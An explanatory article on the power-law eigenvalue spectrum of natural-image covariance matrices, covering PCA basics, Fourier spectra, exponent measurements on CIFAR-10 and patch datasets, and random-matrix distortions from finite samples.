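# The power-law covariance spectrum of natural images and what its eigenvectors encode

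## Images as vectors, and what a covariance spectrum is

The covariance spectrum of a collection of pictures is a list of variances, ranked from largest to smallest. Each variance measures how much the pictures differ from one another along one fixed pattern. For natural images, which are photographs of the ordinary world, the variance falls roughly as a power of the rank. The patterns near the top of the list are smooth and span the whole picture, while those near the bottom consist of fine detail. The spectrum matters to engineers who compress pictures and to scientists who study vision. It also appears in theories of machine learning, because in many models the variance along a pattern affects how soon the model learns it.

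### Origins

The question of how predictable pictures are came out of television. Kretzmer's *Statistics of Television Signals* (1952) treats a picture as an array of about 210,000 dots, 500 down and 420 across, and starts from the observation that someone who knows part of a picture can usually guess a good deal of the rest. A channel that carries every dot in full therefore uses capacity to send what the receiver could have predicted. Engineers had to measure this predictability before they could save that capacity.

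Vision scientists soon took up the same idea. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, trace it to Attneave in 1954 and Barlow in 1961, who proposed that early sensory neurons remove redundancy from visual input. If so, judging the eye's code requires knowing what images it has to handle. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, made that argument with six photographs, taken around England and Greece and free of buildings and roads. Field acknowledged that six images could not prove anything general.

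Sirovich and Kirby (1987), in *Low-dimensional procedure for the characterization of human faces*, photographed 115 people, mostly male undergraduates, and looked for a small set of standard pictures that they could mix to make any face. For faces cropped to the eyes and nose, about 40 mixing weights reproduced a face to within 3% error. Turk (2013), in *Over Twenty Years of Eigenfaces*, recalls finding their paper while working with Sandy Pentland for a ratings company on a television set-top box meant to recognise who was watching. The resulting method made the technique famous. Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Face Recognition Using Eigenfaces*, named it after its standard pictures, which are eigenvectors of a covariance matrix.

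### From a picture to a covariance matrix

A digital picture is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, is a convenient example because its pictures are only 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers per picture. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the file stores all 1,024 red values first, row by row from the top, then the green values, then the blue. Number 33 is the red value at the left end of the second row, and number 1,025 is the green value of the top-left pixel. This list is a vector, or equivalently a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

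The pixels can be listed in any order, as long as every picture uses the same one. Shuffling the list would reorder the entries of everything computed below in the same way and leave the variances unchanged. Smooth patterns come out of the calculation even though nothing in it specifies which pixels are neighbours.

Next comes the mean. Averaging each of the 3,072 numbers over all the pictures gives a mean image, which looks like a blur, and subtracting it from every picture leaves only the departures from average. The covariance of positions i and j is then the average product of their departures:

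C_ij = (1/T) Σ_t (x_i(t) − m_i)(x_j(t) − m_j)

Here T is the number of pictures, x_i(t) is the i-th number of picture t, and m_i is the mean of that number over the collection. The entry C_ij is large and positive if positions i and j tend to be brighter than average in the same pictures, and close to zero if their values have no linear relationship. When i and j are the same position, the formula gives that position's variance. The full table, called the covariance matrix, has 3,072 rows and columns for CIFAR-10, or about 9.4 million entries. Nearly half of them are duplicates because C_ij equals C_ji.

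### Eigenvectors and eigenvalues

The 9.4 million entries are too many to read, so the next step is to find a better set of axes. Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show how. If we plot each picture as a dot, with one pixel's brightness on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical, the dots form a long thin cloud along the diagonal because the two pixels usually have similar brightness. Simoncelli and Olshausen use a two-pixel plot like this to illustrate the method. Rotating the axes until they line up with the cloud makes the values along them uncorrelated. One new axis measures what the two pixels share and the other measures their difference. If each pixel has variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, the variance is 1.8 along the long axis and 0.2 along the short one, and the total is still 2.

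The same turn of the axes works in 3,072 dimensions. Each new axis is an eigenvector v of the covariance matrix, a list of weights of total length 1 for which

C v = λ v

Multiplying the covariance matrix by a unit-length eigenvector v stretches or shrinks v without changing its direction, and the scaling factor λ is the eigenvalue. Because v has one weight per pixel value, it can be displayed as an image. Subtracting the mean image from a photograph, multiplying each resulting value by the matching weight and adding the products gives a coefficient that measures how much of this pattern the photograph contains. The variance of this coefficient across the collection equals λ.

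The eigenvectors are also called principal components, or modes. By convention, they are numbered from largest eigenvalue to smallest, so mode 1 is the direction in which the images vary most. Mode 2 is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to mode 1, and each later mode is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Modes near the start of this ranking are called leading modes, and those near the end are called trailing modes.

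The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of all the pixels, so dividing λ_n by that sum gives the share of variance that mode n explains. The shares have a practical meaning. Suppose someone stores only the first k coefficients of each picture and rebuilds the picture from them. The mean squared error is then the sum of the eigenvalues left out, and no other choice of k fixed patterns gives a smaller one. (Sirovich and Kirby's 3% is a different measure, the length of the error vector relative to the whole picture with the mean face included, so it does not translate into 97% of the variance.)

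### A worked example with four pixels

A simple example is an image of four grey pixels arranged in a ring, so that each pixel has two neighbours and one pixel opposite. Suppose each pixel has variance 1, neighbours have covariance 0.8, and opposite pixels have covariance 0.7. These values are invented, but covariance also falls with distance in real photographs. The first row of the covariance matrix is 1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8, and each later row is the one above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

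We can find the eigenvectors by trying likely patterns. Multiplying the matrix by the uniform pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) makes every entry 1 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 3.3, so the uniform pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3.3. The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) is light on one side of the ring and dark on the other. Multiplying the matrix by it gives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 in the first entry, 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 in the second, −0.3 in the third and 0 in the fourth, which is 0.3 times the pattern. Rotating the pattern a quarter turn around the ring gives (0, 1, 0, −1), which has the same eigenvalue. The alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 1 − 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.1.

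| Pattern | Light-dark cycles round the ring | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 3.3 | 82.5% |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 | 0.3 | 7.5% |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 | 0.3 | 7.5% |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | 0.1 | 2.5% |

(The patterns appear here without the scaling to length 1, which does not affect the eigenvalues.)

Smooth patterns come first because the pixels mostly rise and fall together. The uniform pattern adds the four pixels, so their shared variation accumulates. The alternating pattern subtracts each pixel from neighbours that nearly match it, so almost all of the variation cancels. All four pixels have the same variance in this example, so the 33-fold difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues comes entirely from the covariances between pixels. In real data, a few underlying factors can make many measurements vary together. Maillard and Goldt (2026),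 in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, give illumination and pose as examples for images.

When two modes have equal variance, as the two with value 0.3 do here, any two perpendicular mixtures of them serve equally well, such as (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Individual eigenvectors are therefore meaningful only when their eigenvalues are distinct. In real data, the trailing eigenvalues lie close together, so a different sample of pictures can produce noticeably different trailing modes.

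Whitening divides each coefficient by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that every mode has a variance of 1. In the ring, it shrinks the uniform component by a factor of 1.8 and enlarges the alternating one by a factor of 3.2. Whitening removes all the structure that the covariance matrix describes, but Simoncelli and Olshausen point out that a whitened photograph still has visible lines and contours, and that random noise with the spectrum of a natural image has no edges. Edges depend on relationships among more than two pixels at a time, which covariance does not measure.

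### Spatial frequency

The patterns in the table are waves, and the second column counts their cycles. The number of light-dark cycles that a wave makes across a given width of picture is its spatial frequency, f. Low frequencies correspond to gradual shading and high ones to fine detail. Any row of N pixels is a sum of such waves:

x_p = Σ_f [a_f cos(2πfp/N) + b_f sin(2πfp/N)]

where p is the position along the row, counted from 0, and f runs from 0 up to N/2. For N = 4 the formula yields exactly the four patterns of the ring. A ring picture whose pixels stand at 3, 2, 1 and 2 above the mean, for example, is twice the uniform pattern plus once the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0). This set of waves is the Fourier basis. It neither loses nor adds information: Field's illustration is a row of 18 pixels that 18 wave coefficients describe completely. In a two-dimensional picture each wave also has an orientation,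 and in one 32 pixels wide the finest wave running straight across has 16 cycles, one light pixel and one dark pixel to each.

Unlike the Fourier basis, the eigenvectors depend on the collection of pictures. The two coincide in the ring because the covariance of two pixels there depends only on their separation, a property called stationarity. Photographs are only approximately stationary, since they have borders and the sky is usually at the top. Many studies still use Fourier waves instead of eigenvectors and report the power spectrum S(f), the mean squared strength of the waves at frequency f.

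### Power laws and their exponents

A spectrum follows a power law if

λ_n = c · n^(−α)

for some constant c and exponent α. Taking logarithms of both sides turns this into log λ_n = log c − α log n, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. That is why papers plot spectra on log-log axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor. A steeper line means a larger α and a faster decline. The definition that Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, use requires the relation to hold only between a smallest and a largest eigenvalue, and that allowance matters for real data, where the line tends to bend at the ends.

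Suppose λ_n = n^(−1.3) over 3,072 modes, which is a realistic exponent for CIFAR-10. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) fitted an exponent of 1.29 to ranks 1 to 100 of its spectrum and 1.35 to ranks 11 to 200, so the estimate depends slightly on the range chosen. With an exponent of 1.3, every doubling of the rank divides the variance by about 2.5. Mode 1 has about 400 times the variance of mode 100 and about 34,000 times that of mode 3,072. It holds 28% of the total variance. The first ten modes hold 63% and the first hundred about 85%, while the last two thirds of the modes share around 3%. These shares are quite sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 1, the first hundred modes would hold only 60%.

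A power-law spectrum has no natural cutoff between components to keep and components to discard. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) contrast it with the textbook case for principal components, in which a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest and an analyst can discard the remainder as noise. A power-law spectrum has no such gap, and each additional component captures a little more of the variance.

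Published exponents need careful reading because papers define α differently. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu write λ_n ∝ n^(−α), as above. Maloney and colleagues write n^(−(1+α)), as do Levi and Oz (2023) in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, define α through the typical size of a coefficient, which is the square root of its variance, so their eigenvalues fall as n^(−2α). The spectrum n^(−1.3) therefore has α = 1.3, 0.3 or 0.65, depending on the paper. The definition is not always obvious where a value is quoted. For example, *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) repeats Levi and Oz's finding that α is at most 1/2 for real image collections, which means an eigenvalue exponent of at most 1.5.

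From here on, α is the exponent in the eigenvalue spectrum, λ_n ∝ n^(−α), and values from papers that use another convention are converted to this one. The exponent of the power spectrum is γ, in S(f) ∝ f^(−γ), where f is spatial frequency. Because power is squared amplitude, γ is twice the exponent that some authors report for amplitude. α and γ are not interchangeable, because α describes how eigenvalues fall with rank and γ describes how power falls with frequency.

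### The image collections

Besides CIFAR-10, three collections come up repeatedly. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. FFHQ has 70,000 sharper and more varied face photographs from Flickr, at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. ImageNet is a very large set of labelled photographs. Most studies use a subset of about 1.3 million, sorted into 1,000 categories of objects and animals.

Large pictures make the covariance matrix hard to compute. At the usual ImageNet resolution of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, a picture is a vector of about 150,000 numbers, and the covariance matrix has over 22 billion entries. The number of pictures also limits the spectrum, because T pictures can yield at most T eigenvalues above zero, however many pixels they have. Sirovich and Kirby used this limit in 1987. Their full 16,384 by 16,384 matrix was too large for the computers of the time, but they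 could recover the modes with nonzero eigenvalues from a 115 by 115 matrix of comparisons between faces instead of pixels. Researchers today more often shrink the pictures or cut them into patches. Levi and Oz, for example, reduced CelebA to grey pictures of 109 × 89 pixels. Spectra reported for CelebA in two papers may therefore come from rather different sets of vectors.

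## Measured spectra of photographs and image datasets

Vision scientists made the first measurements on individual photographs. They split each one into Fourier waves and plotted power against frequency. Machine-learning researchers mostly work with whole collections and compute the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Both methods give nearly straight lines on log-log axes, but the slopes vary a good deal, partly because of the pictures and partly because of researchers' choices before and during the fit.

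### Fourier spectra

Field (1987) scanned six landscape negatives at 256 × 256 pixels with 256 levels of grey. Lenses and film processing blur the finest detail, which makes the measured spectrum steeper than the scene's. Field therefore photographed a point of light with the same camera and film, and used the measured spread of the point to correct the results. After averaging over all orientations, Field found that amplitude fell with a slope of about −1 in all six photographs, so γ was about 2. Field called this description "by no means perfect" and expected it not to fit some scenes, such as a field of grass or the night sky.

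Field's second plot is a stricter test because it would be flat if γ were exactly 2. In a two-dimensional picture, the number of waves with frequencies between f and 2f grows as f². With γ = 2, the average power per wave falls as 1/f², so each octave (doubling of frequency) has the same total power. Field's octave totals varied from photograph to photograph, but no octave consistently had more power than the others.

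Tolhurst, Tadmor and Chao (1992) measured a larger sample of 135 photographs and found amplitude slopes from −0.8 to −1.5, with a mean of −1.2. In terms of power, γ ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 and averaged 2.4. When frequency rises a hundredfold, power falls by a factor of about 1,600 in the photograph with the shallowest spectrum and by a factor of a million in the one with the steepest. Subject matter accounts for some of this variation. For example, photographs of faces have steeper spectra than landscapes, which is relevant to the face datasets CelebA and FFHQ.

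In *Statistics of Natural Images*, Ruderman and Bialek (1993) fitted one exponent to a whole set of photographs instead. They worked in a New Jersey wood in spring, starting from random points along a path and turning the camera until no nearby object was in view. A picture 256 pixels wide covers frequencies from 1 to 128 cycles per picture, roughly a hundredfold range. To extend this range, they combined 45 wide shots, each 15 degrees across, with 25 telephoto shots, each 3 degrees across. The spectra of the two sets overlap in the middle and together follow a straight line over a range of about 300-fold, with γ = 1.81 ± 0.01. The ±0.01 is the margin of error for the average over 70 photographs of one wood. Tolhurst, Tadmor and Chao's range is a better guide to how far the next photograph might depart from 1.81.

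Ruderman and Bialek tested whether natural scenes are scale-invariant, meaning that their statistics stay the same when the scale changes. They claimed scale invariance only for the set of scenes as a whole, and they also checked it without using the spectrum. They averaged contrast over square blocks of six sizes, from 1 to 32 pixels wide, and plotted a histogram of the block averages for each size. After they rescaled the histograms to the same spread, all six coincided. The histograms had many more extreme values than a bell curve, even for blocks of about 1,000 pixels. An average of 1,000 independent values would closely follow a bell curve, so distant pixels must still vary together.

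These results give a rough estimate of the eigenvalue exponent α. If the eigenvectors were waves ranked from low frequency to high, a wave's rank would grow as the square of its frequency f, because the number of waves below f grows as f². The exponent α would then be half of γ, which gives 1 for Field's photographs, 0.9 for the New Jersey wood and 1.2 for the average photograph in Tolhurst, Tadmor and Chao's sample.

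The two exponents are easy to confuse when their values coincide. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) reports a γ of about 2 for photographs and about 1.29 for their latent codes, the smaller arrays of numbers that an autoencoder compresses pictures into and that many image generators operate on. One fit to CIFAR-10 also gives 1.29, but for the eigenvalue exponent α. A γ of 1.29 corresponds to an α of only about 0.65, so the latent codes have a much flatter spectrum than CIFAR-10.

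### Eigenvalues of whole CIFAR-10 pictures

For whole pictures, the most direct measurements are those of Paquette and colleagues on CIFAR-10. They obtained their exponent of 1.35 from the 50,000 training pictures by fitting an ordinary least-squares line to log eigenvalue against log rank, from rank 11 to rank 200. The fit's R² of 0.999 implies here that a typical eigenvalue lies only about 3% from the line, though any steadily falling curve has a high R².

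They left out the first ten ranks so they could use the same window for the internal signals of trained networks, where the leading modes carry the averages of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They caution that slopes depend on the window and that only comparisons within a single window are meaningful.

This exponent is close to their 1.29 for ranks 1 to 100, but both fits cover only the largest eigenvalues. Neither extends past the first 200 of the 3,072 modes, which are 6.5% of the modes but hold about 90% of the variance if α is 1.3.

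### Patches from four collections

In *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?*, Karimian, Mohades and Lederer (2026) examine eigenvalues further down the spectrum. Their theorems about image generators assume that the eigenvalues lie between two power-law curves with the same exponent, and they test this assumption on real photographs in an appendix.

They used CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with its hundred classes, and two collections of larger photographs, DIV2K and BSDS500. They cut square colour patches from these at random positions. The patches were 8 or 16 pixels wide for the CIFAR collections and 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide for the other two, which makes ten cases. With three colour values per pixel, the patches are vectors of 192, 768 or 3,072 numbers.

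For each dataset, three separate spectra were computed from patches of different photographs. The training spectrum was used to fit the curves, the validation spectrum to choose between versions of a curve, and the test spectrum to measure the final error. The CIFAR training, validation and test sets had 6,000, 2,000 and 2,000 patches, one per picture. The DIV2K and BSDS500 sets each had 1,600 patches, 16 from each of 100 photographs, except DIV2K's validation set, which used 80 photographs. Patches from the same photograph share its lighting and subject, so 1,600 of them carry less information than 1,600 patches from different photographs would.

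Every fit started at rank 8 because the first few modes mostly describe overall brightness and colour and were set aside to be examined separately. The fits stopped at a quarter of the dimension or a quarter of the number of patches, whichever was smaller, because beyond that point the eigenvalues of a sample are unreliable estimates of those of the full population of patches. Each fit used 60 ranks within this range, equally spaced on the logarithmic axis, so that ranks 8 to 16 counted as much as ranks 96 to 192.

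The table gives their exponents. The single-law column shows the range over the three sets, and the last three columns describe a broken power law they fitted to the training set.

| Collection | Patch width | Ranks fitted | α, single power law | α before the break | α after the break | Rank of the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 8–48 | 1.82–1.85 | 1.28 | 2.04 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 8–192 | 1.57–1.60 | 1.42 | 2.05 | 74 |
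| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8–48 | 1.83–1.84 | 1.74 | 2.43 | 34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16 | 8–192 | 1.56–1.58 | 1.43 | 1.96 | 74 |
| DIV2K | 8 | 8–48 | 1.65–1.70 | 1.51 | 2.43 | 34 |
| DIV2K | 16 | 8–192 | 1.49–1.55 | 1.29 | 2.12 | 74 |
| DIV2K | 32 | 8–319 | 1.27–1.38 | 1.19 | 1.87 | 153 |
| BSDS500 | 8 | 8–48 | 1.57–1.64 | 1.52 | 2.40 | 34 |
| BSDS500 | 16 | 8–192 | 1.38–1.43 | 1.26 | 2.41 | 102 |
| BSDS500 | 32 | 8–399 | 1.24–1.27 | 1.20 | 2.54 | 270 |

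Different photographs from the same collection give nearly the same exponent. The three single-law exponents in each row differ by at most 0.11, and by at most 0.03 for the CIFAR collections. Patch size affects the exponent much more. In BSDS500, the training exponent falls from 1.64 at 8 pixels to 1.40 at 16 and 1.24 at 32.

### Is it really a power law?

A spectrum that looks straight when plotted may still fit another curve better, so Karimian and colleagues compared three: a single power law, an exponential, and a broken power law with one exponent up to some rank and another after it. In an exponential, each step in rank divides the variance by the same factor, so the variance would soon become negligible and a modest number of modes would be enough for almost any purpose. They scored each curve by its mean squared error in the logarithm of the eigenvalues on the test set.

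The exponential fit worse than the single power law in all ten cases, with 2.4 to 20 times the error. The size of the gap depends mostly on how many ranks the window covers. For 32-pixel BSDS500 patches, where the ranks span a factor of 50, the power law misses a typical eigenvalue by about 13% and the exponential by a factor of about 1.7. For 8-pixel CIFAR-10 patches, where the ranks span only a factor of 6, the typical errors are about 10% for the power law and 16% for the exponential, and data this limited would not strongly support either curve.

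The broken power law did best. It can never fit the training set worse than the single law, because it becomes the single law when its two exponents are equal, so the test set is the meaningful comparison. There, its error was 1.1 to 6.8 times lower. The gain was smallest for 8-pixel DIV2K patches and largest for 16-pixel CIFAR-10 patches, where the broken law was typically off by about 6%, compared with about 14% for the single law.

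The break falls between 5% and 17% of the dimension. Its rank is not fixed: in DIV2K it moves from 34 to 74 to 153 as the patches grow. Karimian and colleagues interpret the break as the beginning of a gradual loss of fine detail, and they warn that its location is approximate because they tried only nine candidate ranks. The 8-pixel patches of the two CIFAR collections have almost identical single-law exponents, yet the break is at rank 16 in one and rank 34 in the other, and the exponents before it are 1.28 and 1.74 respectively. Because the bend is smooth, small differences in the data can move the break a long way.

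If the power law were exact, multiplying each eigenvalue by n^α would give the same number at every rank. Karimian and colleagues divided the largest of these products by the smallest, and the ratio never exceeded 2.42 within the fitting windows. In the widest window, the eigenvalues fall by a factor of more than 100, so a single exponent captures most of the decline even though it ignores the bend. The bend accounts for between 44% and 96% of the remaining spread on a logarithmic scale, and the rest is scatter of individual eigenvalues.

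### The two ends

The four collections differ in their largest eigenvalues, which lie outside the fitted ranks. In DIV2K and BSDS500, the first few eigenvalues reach 3 to 7 times the upper edge of the band that contains the fitted ranks. Karimian and colleagues attribute them to average brightness and to contrasts between colours. In the CIFAR collections, the first seven eigenvalues exceed the band by at most 10%. This is probably why Paquette and colleagues could start one of their two CIFAR-10 fits at rank 1 and still get a value close to the other fit's.

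*A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (2022) reports that the first mode holds about 24% of the variance in the 50,000 pictures of ImageNet's validation set, and that a mode contrasting orange with blue holds 3.3%. A pure power law with an exponent of about 1.3 also gives its first mode about a quarter of the variance, so a dominant first mode does not by itself show that the top of the spectrum departs from a power law.

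In every case, the smallest eigenvalues fall off faster than the fitted power law. This steeper decline begins between a third and a half of the way through the ranks for 8- and 16-pixel patches. For 32-pixel patches it begins at 16% to 20%, though with only 1,600 patches the sample itself distorts the lower ranks. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* describes a similar three-part shape in Levi and Oz's spectra, with about ten large eigenvalues, a power-law middle and a long tail of small ones.

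Karimian and colleagues put the steep end down to cameras and file formats, and list four causes:

- Optical blur spreads the light from each point over several pixels.
- Anti-aliasing filters remove detail that is too fine for the pixel grid, which would otherwise show up as false patterns.
- Demosaicing fills in missing colours. Most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels.
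- JPEG compression splits a picture into small blocks of waves and rounds their strengths, most coarsely for the finest waves, many of which it sets to zero.

All four would weaken fine detail, so the explanation is plausible. But the authors did not test it, for instance by comparing the same photographs with and without JPEG compression, and the mix of causes must differ between collections. CIFAR pictures are web photographs shrunk to 32 pixels, and the shrinking probably affected their finest remaining detail more than the original cameras did. Field tried to remove one of these effects by correcting for blur, but the patch spectra have no such correction. They describe the files that models train on, which may be what a machine-learning researcher wants, but their high-frequency end is poor evidence about the photographed scenes.

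### Why the pixel variances are flat

The variances of individual pixels show none of this structure. Maillard and Goldt plotted the covariance eigenvalues and the pixel variances for greyscale images 64 pixels wide, using CelebA faces and random patches of ImageNet photographs. The eigenvalues fall roughly as a power law over several orders of magnitude, while the pixel variances are comparable across the whole image. Both sets add up to the same total variance, but they can differ because of how the modes spread over the pixels.

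With the mean removed, a picture is a sum of modes, each multiplied by its coefficient. The coefficients are uncorrelated, so their contributions to the variance of pixel i simply add:

Var(x_i) = Σ_n λ_n v_n(i)²

Here v_n(i) is the weight of mode n at pixel i. The squared weights of each mode add up to 1, so a mode that covers all d pixels evenly has a squared weight of 1/d at each one and adds λ_n/d to the variance of every pixel. If all the modes are spread evenly, every pixel has the same variance, however steeply the eigenvalues decline.

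In the ring of four pixels from the first section, every pixel has a variance of 1, although the largest eigenvalue is 33 times the smallest. The uniform pattern has an eigenvalue of 3.3 and contributes 3.3/4 = 0.825 to each pixel's variance. The alternating pattern has an eigenvalue of 0.1 and contributes 0.1/4 = 0.025. The other two patterns each have an eigenvalue of 0.3. One covers the first and third pixels and the other covers the second and fourth, so each pixel receives 0.3/2 = 0.15 from one of them. The total for each pixel is 0.825 + 0.025 + 0.15 = 1.

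If the pixels in a collection of images varied independently, each mode would be a single pixel, and the eigenvalues would be the pixel variances. Flat pixel variances combined with steep eigenvalues therefore mean that the pixels are correlated and the modes extend over many of them, but the modes need not be smooth. Maillard and Goldt built a model of image data by assigning power-law variances to a fixed set of perpendicular, spread-out patterns, and it reproduces both the flat pixel variances and the steep eigenvalues. Fourier waves are the natural choice of patterns, but according to Maillard and Goldt, the patterns from a random rotation, which look like noise, would work as well.

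Many researchers divide each pixel by its own standard deviation before computing principal components. This hardly changes the slope of the spectrum when the standard deviations are nearly equal, because it is then almost the same as dividing the whole matrix by a constant.

### How far one exponent describes a collection

For whole CIFAR-10 pictures, an exponent of about 1.3 describes the first 200 modes to within a few percent. For patches, one exponent describes the middle of the spectrum to within a factor of about two, but it describes the lower half of the ranks badly in every collection. No single exponent describes natural images in general, since values range from 1.24 to 1.85 within one study using one method, and the half-of-γ rule gives about 1. Levi and Oz's values, which are at most 1.5, overlap with this range.

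The range of ranks fitted accounts for part of the variation in the exponent. In 16-pixel CIFAR-10 patches, the exponent is 1.42 before rank 74 and 2.05 after it, so changing the range could give almost any value in between. This helps explain why two CIFAR-10 studies disagree. Paquette and colleagues found 1.35 for whole pictures over ranks 11 to 200, while Karimian and colleagues found almost 1.6 for 16-pixel patches over ranks 8 to 192. The ranks nearly match, but rank 192 is a quarter of the way through the 768 eigenvalues for patches and only 6% of the way through the 3,072 for whole pictures. The patch fit therefore extends well into the steeper part of its spectrum. The difference in fitting method cannot explain the gap. An ordinary fit gives more weight to the higher ranks because there are more of them, and on a spectrum that steepens, this would have made Paquette and colleagues'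 value the larger of the two.

Patch size also affects the exponent, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the window. At 8 and 16 pixels, the windows cover a quarter of the ranks. At 32 pixels, the small number of patches limits them to between 10% and 13%, which leaves out more of the steep part and lowers the exponent. But the exponent before the break also falls with patch size, from 1.51 to 1.29 to 1.19 in DIV2K and from 1.52 to 1.26 to 1.20 in BSDS500. A likely reason is that small patches contain only high frequencies, which blur and compression have weakened, while larger patches add lower frequencies that blur and compression barely affect. Karimian and colleagues point out that the exponent moves towards the value of about 1 expected from Fourier spectra. Their largest patches still give about 1.25, so it is uncertain whether larger ones would reach that value.

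The effect of colour is less certain, because none of these studies fitted the same pictures in both colour and grey. Colour adds a second family of modes, which describe differences between the red, green and blue values and are ranked together with the brightness modes. This changes the exponent only if the two families fall off at different rates, even if one has much less variance than the other. Different rates are quite possible in photographs that have gone through demosaicing and JPEG compression, which is a reason not to compare grey CelebA directly with colour CIFAR-10.

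Some other preparation steps do not change the slope. Rescaling all pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, for example, only multiplies every eigenvalue by 4. But subtracting each picture's own average brightness removes the uniform pattern entirely. In the four-pixel ring this would delete the mode with 82.5% of the variance, and in photographs it removes most of what the first mode usually carries. A line fitted from rank 1 will therefore be flatter, while one fitted from rank 8 should hardly change. Maillard and Goldt subtracted the average from their ImageNet patches but describe no such step for CelebA. They also discarded ImageNet patches with almost no contrast, which were at most 0.5% of the total. Ruderman and Bialek's logarithm changes the pixel values nonlinearly, so we cannot work out its effect on the slope from the covariance matrix alone.

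These differences matter when a theory takes the exponent as an input. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) studies how quickly the error of small networks falls as they gain parameters. In the theory it builds on, that rate is proportional to α − 1. The paper gives 1.0 to 1.2 as the usual range of α for natural images, about half the γ values measured by Field and by Tolhurst, Tadmor and Chao. Raising α from 1.1 to 1.35, the value Paquette and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, raises α − 1 from 0.1 to 0.35 and makes the predicted rate 3.5 times as high. At α = 1, the theory predicts no improvement. The paper avoids the problem by measuring the exponent on CIFAR-100, the dataset it uses to test its networks.

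## Comparing measured spectra with random-matrix models

A straight line on a rank plot is weaker evidence for a power law than it looks. Sorting puts the eigenvalues in decreasing order whatever the data, so the points cannot scatter the way ordinary measurements do. The eigenvalues are also only estimates, because they come from a sample of T pictures. The largest tend to come out too large and the smallest too small. Random-matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of large tables of random numbers, predicts the size of these errors, so researchers can use it to test whether a measured spectrum is consistent with a true power law.

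### How a finite sample distorts eigenvalues

Suppose every mode has a true variance of 1, as in images of pure static. In any finite set of such images, some directions vary more than others by chance. Mode 1 is the direction with the most measured variance, and the last mode is the one with the least. In thousands of dimensions, there are so many directions to choose from that the measured variances of these two modes are far from 1.

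The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the resulting spread. Let q = d/T be the number of values per picture divided by the number of pictures. When both numbers are large, the sample eigenvalues fill the range from (1 − √q)² to (1 + √q)², with density

ρ(λ) = √[(λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)] / (2πqλ)

where λ₋ and λ₊ are the two ends of the range and the density is the share of eigenvalues per unit of λ. If there are more dimensions than pictures, a share 1 − 1/q of the eigenvalues is exactly zero and the formula describes the rest. Here are the ranges that static would give at some of the sample sizes behind the measured spectra:

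| Sample | d | T | q | Nonzero sample eigenvalues if all true ones are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole CIFAR-10 pictures | 3,072 | 50,000 | 0.06 | 0.57 to 1.56 |
| CIFAR-10 patches, 16 pixels | 768 | 6,000 | 0.13 | 0.41 to 1.84 |
| DIV2K patches, 16 pixels | 768 | 1,600 | 0.48 | 0.09 to 2.87 |
| DIV2K patches, 32 pixels | 3,072 | 1,600 | 1.92 | 0.15 to 5.69 |

A rank plot of the third row would fall by a factor of 30 although the true spectrum is flat.

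The same limits apply to unequal eigenvalues. For Gaussian data with any true spectrum, the n-th sample eigenvalue lies, to a good approximation, between (1 − √q)² and (1 + √q)² times the n-th true one. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, sampling can therefore change an eigenvalue by a factor of less than two. With 1,600 DIV2K patches, it could cut a small one to a tenth of its true value. (Photographs are not Gaussian, so their errors may be somewhat larger.)

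The Silverstein equation goes further and gives the whole density for unequal eigenvalues. In a sample, modes that are truly uncorrelated show small chance correlations, which mix them, so the error in each eigenvalue depends on all the others. The equation handles this through an unknown function m(z) that satisfies

m(z) = 1 / [−z + (1/T) Σ_n λ_n / (1 + λ_n m(z))]

where the λ_n are the true eigenvalues. The sum over all modes is what ties them together. Solving for m numerically just off the real number line gives the density, which is proportional to the imaginary part of m. If every λ_n is 1, the answer is the Marchenko–Pastur law.

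For a true power law, the number of eigenvalues above λ varies as λ^(−1/α), so the density falls as λ^(−1−1/α). In an undated blog post, *Does Natural Data Really Have a Power-Law Spectrum?*, Hillman, a physicist at Caltech, worked out how a finite sample changes this density. With α = 1.7 and almost as many dimensions as samples, the large eigenvalues keep the expected density, but the density of the small ones changes to λ^(−1/2), as it does for white noise. On a rank plot, the k-th eigenvalue from the bottom then grows as k², so the line drops steeply at its end. This drop is hard to distinguish by eye from a real departure from the power law.

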